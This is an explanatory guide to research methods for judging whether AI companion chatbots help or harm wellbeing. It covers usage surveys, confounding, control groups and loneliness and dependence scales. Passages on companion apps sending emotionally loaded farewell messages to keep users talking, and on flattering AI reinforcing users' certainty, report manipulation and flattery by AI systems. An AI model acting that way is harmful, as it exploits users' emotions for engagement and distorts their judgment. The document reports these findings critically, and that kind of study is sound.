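# How to measure whether AI companions harm or help their users' wellbeing

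## What AI companions are and why their effects are hard to measure

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell apps for this purpose, such as Replika and Nomi. Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, from fictional heroes to romantic partners. Other people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude in much the same way, though its maker did not build it as a companion. The definition is based on use because a person can have a long talk about a divorce with either kind of product.

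Defining companions by use makes their users harder to count, because people describe their own use inconsistently. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but slightly over half used terms like "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing their chatbots in their own words. In the chat transcripts that 244 of them shared, more than 80% of sessions focused on emotional and social support.

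### How many people use them

Published usage shares range from 3% to 77%, and much of that range comes from differences in the questions asked. The figures for US adults come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people. Pew Research Center's *Teens & Technology* (2025) covers which chatbots US teenagers use, and *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) covers what they use them for. Both draw on the same survey of 1,458 people aged 13 to 17.

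Two much higher figures for teenagers come from Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that studies children's media. It announced the older figure in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), and CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* gives the exact share. The newer figure appears in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

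Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) questioned 2,028 adults in Britain before a trial, as they report in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) also covers Britain. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey by the polling firm Gallup of more than 16,000 young people in 16 countries.

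| Respondents | What the survey asked | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, February 2026 | Do you ever use chatbots for companionship? | 4% | Pew Research Center |
| US adults, February 2026 | Do you ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice? | 10% | Pew Research Center |
| US adults, February 2026 | Which of these chatbots do you ever use? | Character.AI 3%, ChatGPT 44% | Pew Research Center |
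| US ages 13–17, autumn 2025 | Which of these chatbots do you ever use? | Character.AI 9%, ChatGPT 59% | Pew Research Center |
| US ages 13–17, autumn 2025 | Have you ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice? | 12% | McClain and colleagues |
| US ages 13–17, spring 2025 | Have you ever used an AI companion? (broad definition, see below) | 72% | CSBA |
| US teenagers, 2026 | Have you ever used AI in your free time? (chatbots and companions pooled) | 77% | Youth AI Safety Institute |
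| UK adults, published 2025 | Have you used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year? | 33% | Kirk and colleagues |
| UK regular users of language models, December 2025 | Do you use them for personal and emotional support, such as talking through problems? | 31% | Oxford Internet Institute |
| Ages 15–22 in 16 countries, 2026 | Have you used AI as a companion? | 33% | Gault |

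*Some wordings are shortened.*

The 12% and 72% figures are for the same country, age group and year. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that the larger figure is based on defining companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". This definition included ChatGPT and Claude as well as the dedicated apps, so a teenager who had only joked with ChatGPT could reasonably have answered yes. Estimates also depend on how often someone has to use a companion to be counted. A third of the British adults had used AI socially at some point in the year, but 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

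Dedicated products account for a small part of AI companion use. Kirk and colleagues found that general assistants outnumbered purpose-built companions by 68% to 5%. A study of Character.AI users therefore covers a minority whose habits may be unusual. Most companion use probably happens inside general assistants, where it is harder to isolate because people also use them for things like homework and recipes.

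### Findings that appear to conflict

Short experiments suggest that AI companions relieve loneliness. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found this in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* reports that one 15-minute chat relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Surveys, however, link some kinds of use to worse wellbeing. The young people in Gallup's survey who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the rest, and heavy Character.AI users with few offline ties tended to report lower wellbeing. Trials that last weeks mostly find little change. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible psychosocial benefit after four weeks. In a two-week student trial described in The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), a chatbot reduced loneliness by about 2%, as much as writing one sentence a day in a journal. A large exception is *Do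 Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), which found that 28 days of daily AI conversations made French adults lonelier and less satisfied with life.

These results don't strictly contradict each other, because they concern different people over different spans of time and compare the chatbot with different things. But someone who has to act on them needs to know which one applies. Users and parents decide whether an evening habit of talking to a companion is worth keeping. Courts are hearing lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users, regulators are deciding what to restrict, and developers are choosing how warm to make the next model. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) summarises a June 2026 poll in which 39% of US adults thought chatbots mostly hurt people who use them for loneliness,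 and 19% thought they mostly help.

### Association and effect

Suppose 1,000 adults fill in a loneliness questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Two hundred of them talk to an AI companion most evenings. One of the 200 is Nadia, who started after a break-up in the spring.

The *effect* of the companion on Nadia is the difference between her loneliness today and what it would have been without the companion. Nobody, including Nadia, can observe the second number, so users' own judgments are weak evidence. In Pew Research Center's survey, 74% of chatbot users said chatbots neither helped nor hurt their happiness, 16% said they helped and 9% said they hurt, but each answer relies on a guess about how happy the person would have been without chatbots. Enjoyment is no more reliable as evidence. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) notes that the French participants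 found their AI conversations pleasant during the same month in which their loneliness rose.

A researcher can observe an *association*, which means that two things go together, for whatever reason. Suppose the companion users average 50 on the questionnaire and the other 800 people average 42.5. Whether that 7.5-point gap is large depends on how much people's scores vary, which the *standard deviation* measures. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. If the standard deviation here is 15 points, the gap is half a standard deviation, or 0.5 SD, and the average user is lonelier than roughly 69% of non-users. Expressing gaps in standard deviations lets readers compare studies that used different questionnaires.

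A *correlation* describes the same pattern on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means the two things have no straight-line relation. In this example it is 0.2. This looks smaller than half a standard deviation, partly because only one person in five uses a companion, but both numbers describe the same data. Researchers can make a finding look larger or smaller by choosing which one to report.

Now suppose the companion does nothing at all. The gap can still appear:

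| | Companion users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Recent break-up | 100 people, average loneliness 60 | 100 people, average loneliness 60 |
| No recent break-up | 100 people, average loneliness 40 | 700 people, average loneliness 40 |
| Everyone | 50 | 42.5 |

Within each row, users and non-users are equally lonely. The difference in the bottom line of the table arises only because half the people with a recent break-up took up a companion, compared with one in eight of the others. The break-up is a *confounder* because it influences both companion use and loneliness, which creates an association between them that is not an effect of one on the other. Researchers can adjust for break-ups by comparing people within rows, but only if they asked about them.

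Loneliness may also lead people to use AI companions. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study whose results suggest that loneliness and chatbot use influence each other. Gallup's researchers said explicitly that their survey could not show which came first.

A *mediator* is a step on the path from the companion to the outcome. Perhaps Nadia used to spend Fridays with friends, now spends them typing to her companion, and is lonelier as a result. If a researcher adjusts for time with friends, by comparing only people who see their friends equally often, the estimate will leave out this part of the companion's effect. Adjusting for a mediator can therefore remove a real effect, not just a false one as adjusting for a confounder does.

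Confounders and mediators are often hard to tell apart, because one variable can play either role. For example, having few friends before starting to use a companion is a possible confounder, while seeing friends less afterwards is a possible mediator. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Users whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense at the second survey spent 0.17 SD less time with people in person, and those who saw fewer people reported lower wellbeing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues interpret this as companions replacing time with people, which may be right. But all three measurements came from the second survey, so it is also possible that people turned to the chatbot because their social lives had shrunk.

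### Trials and uncertainty

Most of the studies that link companion use with low wellbeing are *observational*, meaning that researchers record what people chose to do. In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign people to groups by chance. For example, a researcher could recruit people from the imaginary 1,000 and flip a coin for each to decide whether they talk to a companion every evening or carry on as usual. People with recent break-ups then end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, as do people with any other trait, including traits nobody thought to measure. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the assignment caused the difference. The result may not hold for someone like Nadia, who went looking for a companion herself.

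Chance still leaves some imbalance between the groups, and a *confidence interval* shows how much uncertainty this adds to the result. Suppose the trial has 100 people in each group and the companion group ends up 3 points less lonely, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 points less lonely to 1 point more lonely. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect in about 95 of every 100 trials. This interval includes zero, but that doesn't show that companions make no difference, because the data also fit a benefit of nearly half a standard deviation. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval around the same 3-point difference would run from about 1.7 to 4.3 points less lonely, which excludes zero.

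The interval accounts only for chance variation. In the observational version of the example, where the companion does nothing, the interval around the 7.5-point gap runs from roughly 5 to 10, which excludes the true effect of zero. Surveying a million people would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

### The precedent of screen time

Psychologists have spent years on a similar dispute over whether phones and social media harm adolescents. One camp, best known through Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, reported serious harm, especially to girls. Another, associated with Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, found associations too small to matter much, most famously in a 2019 reanalysis of large surveys. The two camps often worked from similar data, sometimes the same surveys, but they differed over which outcome to study (depression or general wellbeing) and which kind of use to measure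 (social media or all screen time, usually as estimated by the teenagers themselves). They disagreed about which variables to control for, since one side could treat a variable as a confounder and the other as a mediator. They also interpreted the same effect size differently, with one side converting it into extra cases of depression and the other into a tiny share of the variation between teenagers. Finally, they disagreed about whether any of these findings showed causation.

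Anyone who evaluates AI companions has to choose which outcome to measure, which kind of use to study, and what to compare the chatbot with. Loneliness after a chat is a different outcome from life satisfaction after a year, and an hour of role-play is a different kind of use from an hour of talking about grief. The comparison matters because a conversation with a chatbot may be better for someone than an evening alone but worse than a phone call to a friend.

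## Choosing the comparison: harmful or helpful compared with what, and for whom

Nadia, the user in the earlier example, talks to her companion on a Thursday evening and scores 50 on the loneliness questionnaire afterwards. Call that score Y(companion). Call the score she would have given after spending the evening some other way Y(alternative). The effect of the companion on Nadia that evening is

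Y(companion) − Y(alternative)

Higher scores mean more loneliness, so a negative difference is a benefit. Nadia lived through only one version of the evening, so nobody can observe both scores. A randomised trial can estimate only the average difference between groups.

Even in a randomised trial, the measured effect depends on what the control group does instead of using the companion. Suppose Nadia would have scored 56 for loneliness after sitting alone and 44 after phoning a friend. The companion then makes her 6 points less lonely than sitting alone would have, and 6 points lonelier than the phone call would have. Both are true effects of the same conversation. Trial designers pick one of these alternatives for the control group, sometimes without much thought, and the choice can decide whether the companion looks helpful or harmful.

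### One chatbot against several alternatives

The 15-minute experiment by De Freitas and colleagues is useful because it had several control groups. In April 2023 they recruited 601 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They randomly assigned each person to chat with an AI companion built on GPT-3, chat with the same AI presented as a human, chat with another participant, browse YouTube, or do nothing. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

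| Activity for 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | −6.8 |
| AI presented as a human | 32 | 42.7 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | +4.9 |

Subtracting each comparison group's change in loneliness from the AI companion group's change gives three different effects. The companion reduced loneliness by 11.7 points compared with doing nothing and by 3.7 points compared with YouTube, but did 0.4 points worse than another person. Over 40% of the 11.7 points comes from the group that did nothing getting lonelier. People in that group had to put away their devices and avoid other people and pets, which is probably not how many companion users would otherwise spend the time.

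The groups were small, so these differences are uncertain. Calculated from the published averages and test statistics, the 95% confidence interval for the comparison with doing nothing runs from about 7 to 16 points in the companion's favour. For YouTube, it runs from about 8 points in the companion's favour to 1 point in YouTube's. On this measure, the experiment therefore can't establish the published abstract's claim that companions relieve loneliness more than YouTube does. The interval for the comparison with another person is wider still, so a companion described as "on par" with a human could plausibly be 6 or 7 points better or worse.

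The random assignment also had problems. De Freitas and colleagues excluded about half the recruits for failing comprehension checks, most of them because of one confusing question. The results held when they included those people. Participants who waited more than a minute for a human partner went into the disguised-AI group instead.

The second experiment lasted a week and used GPT-4 with a memory of earlier chats. One group talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day. The control group only filled in a daily loneliness survey, which took a minute or two, and otherwise lived as usual. Among the 676 people in these two groups who completed all seven days, companion users' average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it. Their scores after chatting were about 5 points below the control group's, and the difference was statistically significant on four of the seven days.

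Loneliness also fell in the control group, at least as fast as among the companion users. The gap between the groups did not grow detectably from the first day to the last. The companion seems to have given people some relief each day that did not build up over time, and the published abstract accordingly describes the reductions as "momentary".

### Two weeks with a chatbot, a classmate or a journal

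Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, tested whether daily chats make people less lonely. They recruited 296 first-semester university students, many of whom had just left their friends and families. They randomly assigned the students to text a chatbot called Sam, text another first-semester student, or write a one-sentence journal entry, every day for 14 days. The researchers had built Sam to behave like an ideal friend who listens, remembers and follows up. They measured loneliness before the study and on day 15.

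Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a classmate, compared with 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, an announcement from the researchers' university, UBC, reports that students felt less negative after chatting with Sam, the chatbot, than after journaling. The trial split 296 students three ways, so it could also have missed a benefit of 0.1 or 0.2 SD.

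These results fit those of De Freitas and colleagues once we account for when each team measured loneliness. A chat can lift someone's mood for the evening without changing how lonely they usually feel. In the week-long experiment, loneliness dropped after each session but declined no faster over the week than in the control group. Both teams also compared a chatbot with journaling. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling did, but they measured it straight after the session, while Li and colleagues waited until the day after a fortnight of use.

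"Another person" also meant different things in the two studies. On Mechanical Turk it was an anonymous stranger for 15 minutes, while in the student trial it was a classmate. Metko's summary of the trial in the newsletter BrainPost notes that the pairs met in person at the start. Li told Hepburn in the interview *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that about a third of the pairs exchanged contact details. When the researchers left the chat rooms open for an extra week, 33% of the human pairs kept texting, compared with 14% of Sam's users and 3% of the journal writers. A classmate can become a friend and introduce you to other people, so this was a much stronger alternative than a stranger on the internet.

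### Waiting lists

Trials of mental health products often compare users with people on a waiting list, who get nothing during the trial but expect to receive the product later. This design is cheap and lets everyone eventually use the product, but it can make the product look better than it is.

The 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had fine-tuned to treat mental illness, used this design. Ben Tappin describes the trial and criticism of it in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* Participants had clinical-level symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, and after four weeks those with access to Therabot had improved more than those on the waiting list. Critics objected that being on a waiting list may itself worsen symptoms. It is stressful to know that help exists and you aren't getting it, and people who expect treatment soon may put off looking for it elsewhere.

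Suppose Therabot's users improve by 6 points on some symptom scale, and similar people who have never heard of the trial improve by 3 points on their own. If being on the waiting list holds people back, so that they improve by only 1 point, the trial will report a benefit of 5 points when the benefit over ordinary life is 3. Because the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, it could not support press coverage suggesting that Therabot rivalled human therapy. Tappin adds that a waiting list may still be a realistic comparison for some patients, because therapists are scarce and the alternative to a chatbot can be months without treatment.

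Waiting lists also make a product look better than it is because of participants' expectations. Someone who has just received a new app knows they are in the treatment group, may feel cared for, and may guess what the researchers hope to hear. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app built around a chatbot called Sunnie. The trial assigned 486 US undergraduates either to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to wait. App users ended with 0.33 SD more positive emotion, and their loneliness fell slightly faster, but depression, anxiety and stress did not change detectably. Cachia and colleagues say they cannot rule out that some of the benefit came from taking part in something, whatever the app contained. Two of them work for the company that makes Flourish.

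The waiting list in this trial was still useful, because loneliness fell in both groups as the term went on. Without a control group, the whole decline would have looked like an effect of the app. A better design adds an *active control*, meaning something equally engaging that lacks the ingredient under test. The journal in the student trial is a partial example, though writing one sentence takes much less time than a chat. Flourish also prompts its users to contact other people and do exercises away from the phone, so its results may not carry over to a companion designed mostly to keep the conversation going.

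Comparing a chatbot with ordinary life doesn't guarantee a favorable result. In the French trial that found more loneliness after 28 days of AI conversations, the control group carried on as usual, with no promise of anything later. Osmonbekov reports that some of the 12,365 participants ate alone more often once they began the daily conversations, which suggests that the conversations replaced some of their time with other people. Control participants could keep using any chatbots they already used, so the trial measured the effect of adding personal AI conversations to ordinary life in 2026, which for many people already includes some AI.

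### Starting, stopping, redesigning and banning

People who argue about whether companions are harmful often have different decisions in mind, and each decision needs its own comparison. After her break-up, Nadia wonders whether to install a companion app. A year later, when it has become part of her evenings, she wonders whether to delete it. Deleting the app may not reverse the effect of installing it, because by then her friends may have stopped calling and losing the companion may itself hurt. The app's developer wants to know whether to make it less flattering, and a regulator wants to know whether the country would be better off without it.

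| Question | Comparison that answers it | Tempting substitute that does not |
|---|---|---|
| What does starting do? | Non-users assigned to start, against non-users who carry on as usual | A survey of users and non-users |
| What does stopping do? | Established users assigned to stop, against established users who continue | A trial that gives companions to new users |
| What does one design feature do? | Two versions of the same chatbot that differ only in that feature | A trial of one chatbot against no chatbot |
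| What does the product's existence do to society? | Places or periods with the product, against similar ones without it | A trial of individuals who all live where the product is common |

The week-long study by De Freitas and colleagues comes close to testing the effect of starting to use a companion. So does *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which followed people through three weeks of regular chats. The French trial differs slightly because some participants already talked to AI about personal matters, and the trial asked them to do so daily. The best evidence on stopping comes from deactivation trials such as *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), in which ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than those who gave it up for one day.

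Trials that compare design features are easy to misread as tests of whether chatbots help at all. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 15 minutes with a caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, while a formal assistant built on the same model lowered it by 2.1. This is good evidence that the caring style matters for momentary relief, but it doesn't show how using either chatbot compares with going out for the evening. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial that varied how people talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out that holidays or the season caused the fall.

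Tappin gives the example of a study in *Science*, which found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced they were right than people who discussed it with an unflattering one. The headline conclusion was that flattering AI is harmful. But in one experiment, the researchers had told the unflattering AI to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Without an AI, most people with a grievance would take it to a spouse or a friend, who may well flatter them too. The study is therefore much more useful to a developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot than to someone deciding whether to confide in one at all.

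The effect on society is the hardest of the four to estimate, because companions may change life for people in both groups of a trial. Tappin suggests that once everyone has a chatbot, the friend you would have called may be busy talking to theirs. Companions can then help each user, given what everyone else is doing, and still leave them all lonelier than they would be without companions. Nadia scored 44 after a phone call, 50 after using the companion and 56 after an evening alone. If her friend no longer picks up, she can only use the companion or spend the evening alone, and a trial will correctly find that the companion helps her by 6 points. But in a world without companions, her friend would have answered and she would have scored 44.

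### Which people

The effect of an AI companion probably differs from person to person, because the activity it replaces does. A widower who lives alone may give up an hour of television to talk to his companion, while a student in a shared house may give up an hour with her housemates. If the companion helps him and harms her, the average effect could be close to zero even though both were affected.

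Users' preferences also affect the comparison. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather describe a recent emotional experience to an AI or to a human stranger, then assigned them to one at random. Across two experiments with 944 people in the final analysis, participants rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had asked for the AI. A language model scored the AI's side of the transcripts as equally empathetic towards those who had asked for it and those who had not, so the difference seems to lie in how people received the replies.

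The design is worth copying, even though ratings of a five-minute chat don't measure wellbeing, because it lets a researcher estimate the effect separately for people who want a companion and people who don't. Trials that assign AI conversations to the general public, as the French one did, include many people who would never have confided in a chatbot. Their average effect may be too high or too low for those who would, since the people keenest to use a companion may also be the ones it harms most.

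Shi and colleagues also found that the chat changed whom people wanted to talk to next. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger for a similar conversation, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. A new user's alternative to the companion may therefore change over a few months. Established users also differ from new ones because people who disliked the product have already left, so an effect measured among those who stayed may not apply to someone who has just installed the app.

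The evidence on lonely users conflicts. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that people who started out lonelier felt relief after using the chatbot in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. Part of any drop in loneliness may have nothing to do with the chatbot, because people who score unusually high once tend to score closer to their normal level the next time. The fair comparison is with equally lonely people in a control group. Cachia and colleagues found that Flourish's effects did not reliably differ with students' initial mental health. The Canadian researchers who ran the student trial think companions might do more for isolated people, such as some older adults, than for students surrounded by potential friends. Stanford HAI reports that the Stanford researchers who studied Character.AI users fear isolated people will use companions intensely and withdraw further. Their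 evidence is an association, so it can't show whether companions cause this withdrawal.

In a credible trial, researchers name the subgroups they will compare before it begins, because if they search through enough subgroups afterwards, they will find a difference by chance. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the plan for the French trial, lists initial loneliness, age, gender, remote working and whether people had a partner.

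Minors are almost entirely missing from this evidence, although lawsuits over young users' deaths have driven much of the public argument. De Freitas and colleagues, Fréget and colleagues, and Kirk and colleagues in their British trial all studied adults. Li and colleagues and Cachia and colleagues studied university students. This gap exists partly because trials with minors need parental consent and raise harder ethical questions. Applying results from adults to minors is risky because 14-year-olds' alternatives to a companion include classmates they see every day and parents at home, and because they are still learning how friendships work.

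### Finding out what companions replace

Tappin argues that no single comparison is correct in general, but that anyone who wants to know what chatbots are doing to people should compare chatbot use with whatever those people would otherwise have been doing. Evaluators therefore need to find out what companions replace, and for whom, before they choose a control group.

It is hard to find out what users would have done without a companion. The simplest method is to ask them, but they may not remember or know. Phone and browser records show when a companion takes time from YouTube or messaging apps, but not when it replaces offline activities, such as dinner with a friend. Tappin recommends borrowing from research on social media, which has used time-use diaries, in which people write down what they did through the day, and *ecological momentary assessment*, in which a phone prompts people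 at intervals to report what they are doing and how they feel. Following the same people over months also helps, as do deactivation trials, which show what people do with the time they get back. Researchers will need to repeat these measurements, since the alternatives change as more people use AI.

Once the alternatives are known, a trial with several control groups becomes much more useful. Suppose diaries showed that a companion replaced sitting alone on 20% of occasions, online video on 60% and talking to someone on 20%. Weighting the differences from the 15-minute experiment by these shares gives

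0.2 × (−11.7) + 0.6 × (−3.7) + 0.2 × 0.4 ≈ −4.5

or about 4.5 points less loneliness straight after a chat. If the companion never replaced sitting alone, and half its time came from video and half from conversation, the benefit would shrink to about 1.7 points. The calculation assumes that each difference is the same for everyone, which is doubtful for the reasons above. It also uses an anonymous stranger to stand in for every human conversation. Tappin points out that time with friends and family is missing from the alternatives that De Freitas and colleagues tested, and it is the one that people who worry about companions usually have in mind.

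The right comparison also depends on the decision being made. A parent thinking of deleting an app needs to know what their child would do instead. A university with money to help lonely first-year students should compare a chatbot with the best other use of that money, even if no student would have found that option alone. Pairing students up to text each other costs very little, and in the trial by Li and colleagues it worked better than Sam.

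## Choosing what to measure as wellbeing

A year after installing an AI companion, Nadia might enjoy her evening chats with it, feel calmer after each one, see her friends half as often as before, and score the same on a depression questionnaire. Whether the companion has helped her depends on which of these a researcher counts as wellbeing.

### What the common scales capture

| Outcome | A common measure, with a sample item | Score range | Internal consistency |
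|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | One rating of how good or bad you feel right now | Often 0–100 | None for a single item |
| Loneliness | UCLA-8: "There is no one I can turn to" | 1–4 (average) | 0.84 |
| Loneliness, short form | Three-item scale: "How often do you feel left out?" | 3–9 | 0.72 |
| Social connection | Lubben-6: how many friends you could call on for help | 0–5 (average) | 0.83 |
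| Depression and anxiety | PHQ-4: "Feeling down, depressed, or hopeless" | 0–12 | Above 0.8 |
| General wellbeing | WHO-5: "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | 0–100 | Above 0.8 |
| Thriving | Brief Inventory of Thriving: "My life has a clear sense of purpose" | 1–5 (average) | About 0.9 |
| Time with other people | Daily report of people met or hours spent socialising | Count or hours | None for a single item |
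| Sleep | Jenkins Sleep Scale: how often you had trouble falling asleep | 0–20 | 0.63–0.79 |
| Help-seeking | General Help-Seeking Questionnaire: how likely you are to ask a friend, a doctor and so on | 1–7 per source | 0.85 |
| Emotional dependence | "Craving" part of the Affective Dependence Scale, reworded to name a chatbot | 1–5 (average) | Not established for chatbots |

*Internal consistency* is how closely people's answers to the different questions in a scale agree with one another, measured from 0 to 1. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. A high value means the questions have something in common, but it doesn't show that they measure the right thing.

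Loneliness and social connection are easy to confuse. The UCLA scale measures how people feel about their relationships, while the Lubben scale measures how many relatives and friends they see, confide in and could call for help. Scores on the two can differ because some people feel lonely even with many people around them, while others are content with a few friends. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used both scales in a four-week ChatGPT trial and found that loneliness and socialising both fell slightly. Using only one scale would have missed either the improvement or the decline.

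The PHQ-4 and WHO-5 both cover the past two weeks, but the PHQ-4 measures symptoms. Someone with no symptoms scores 0, and that score can't improve even if they become happier. The WHO-5 measures good feelings, so fewer people start at the best possible score. Thriving inventories also cover qualities such as purpose and belonging, which probably change over months rather than days. Sleep matters because users can talk to a companion at 2 a.m., and help-seeking matters because a companion could replace a visit to a doctor or prompt one.

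Psychologists wrote most of these scales before anyone could talk to a convincing chatbot. One item on the UCLA Loneliness Scale is "I lack companionship", and someone with a companion app may disagree with it because of the app. Their loneliness score would then fall even though they see no more people. Some readers would call that a real benefit and others a flaw in the scale. Researchers should tell respondents whether to count AI, or ask the question once with AI included and once without.

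### Enjoyment and continued use

Enjoyment is not the same as benefit, as the French trial showed, and people can also keep coming back to something that does them no good. Psychologists distinguish *liking* an activity from *wanting* to continue it, and one can occur without the other.

Kirk and colleagues looked for this separation in their British trial, which varied how warmly a chatbot behaved and how much it sought a relationship with users. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants' sadness about conversations ending rose by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with the warm versions. Much of that rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more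 while liking it less, and a company that looked only at usage would see these people as satisfied customers.

Companies can also design products to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp, 2025) analyses 1,200 real farewells across the most-downloaded companion apps and describes a pattern of emotionally loaded messages that appear just as a user tries to leave. If Nadia stays another 20 minutes because her companion seems hurt, those minutes count as engagement but are not evidence that she is better off.

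### Mood minutes after a chat

Mood ratings straight after a conversation are a poor substitute for wellbeing. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots left people about 2.5 points more positive on a 100-point scale than cold ones did. After a month, the difference in emotional health between the two groups was 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out anything but a very small effect.

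Momentary mood is still worth measuring, because relief on a bad evening has some value, but researchers should label it as momentary.

An immediate measurement can also make a conversation look worse than it turns out to be, as a British trial of AI advice showed.

### Following advice without feeling better

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 UK adults in July 2025. Each participant chose a topic from health, careers or relationships and answered questions about it. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Eight were about the participant's problem, and differed in whether the model had extra safety instructions, gave specific or general advice, and knew the participant's details. The ninth, the control, was about a hobby or interest.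 About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice. The rate stayed above 60% even for the most serious problems and the most consequential advice. It was slightly higher when the model had the participant's details (77.7% compared with 73.6%). But 59.5% of people in the hobby group also said they had followed advice, so the measure includes some advice that was easy to follow. The effect of discussing a personal problem is the 16-point difference between the groups, not the 75% in the headlines. People are also somewhat selective about which advice they follow. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few participants adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

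Luettgau and colleagues combined ten measures of wellbeing into one score, on which one unit is roughly one standard deviation. Straight after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, perhaps because talking about a problem is less pleasant than talking about a hobby. Two to three weeks later the difference was 0.02, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. A researcher who measured wellbeing only straight after the chat would have reported harm, and one who measured only whether people followed the advice would have reported success, but the later wellbeing scores support neither conclusion.

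The researchers also checked for harm to individuals that might not show up in the average. They used two-question screens for depression and anxiety, each scored from 0 to 6, and counted people whose score rose to 3 or more, the usual threshold for concern, and people whose score worsened by at least 2 points. About 6–8% did so in each condition, including the hobby group.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11 at the follow-up. This doesn't show that the advice worked, because the corresponding gap in the hobby group was 0.17. People who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons, whatever the advice is about. The trial also can't show whether either conversation was better than none, since everyone in it talked to an AI.

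### Dependence scales that name the chatbot

Emotional dependence means feeling a need for the companion and distress when separated from it. A person who has never used one can't report either. Suppose a trial assigns half its participants to use a companion and half to go without. On a dependence scale from 1 to 5, the users' average rises from 1.0 to 1.4 and the non-users' stays at 1.0. The difference may be statistically significant, but it shows only that the non-users had no companion to miss. For the same reason, a survey will almost always find that heavier users score higher on dependence, whether or not their use harms them.

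Researchers also struggle to take a starting measurement. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness before their trial, but they first measured dependence after a week of chatting, when it averaged 1.45 out of 5. They then adjusted the final dependence scores for this "initial" value. By then, the type of chatbot people were assigned could already have changed their dependence. If one version made people dependent within days, the adjustment would remove part of that effect.

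Another problem arises when two groups answer questions about different things. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed 149 people for five weeks. It asked 89 of them to use a particular chatbot for social and emotional conversations for at least 10 minutes a day, and the other 60 to carry on as usual. Agreement with a statement about feeling attached to the AI rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second. But the first group rated the chatbot they had been using, while the second rated AI in general, which is harder to feel attached to. Even after these increases, the average answer was below the neutral midpoint.

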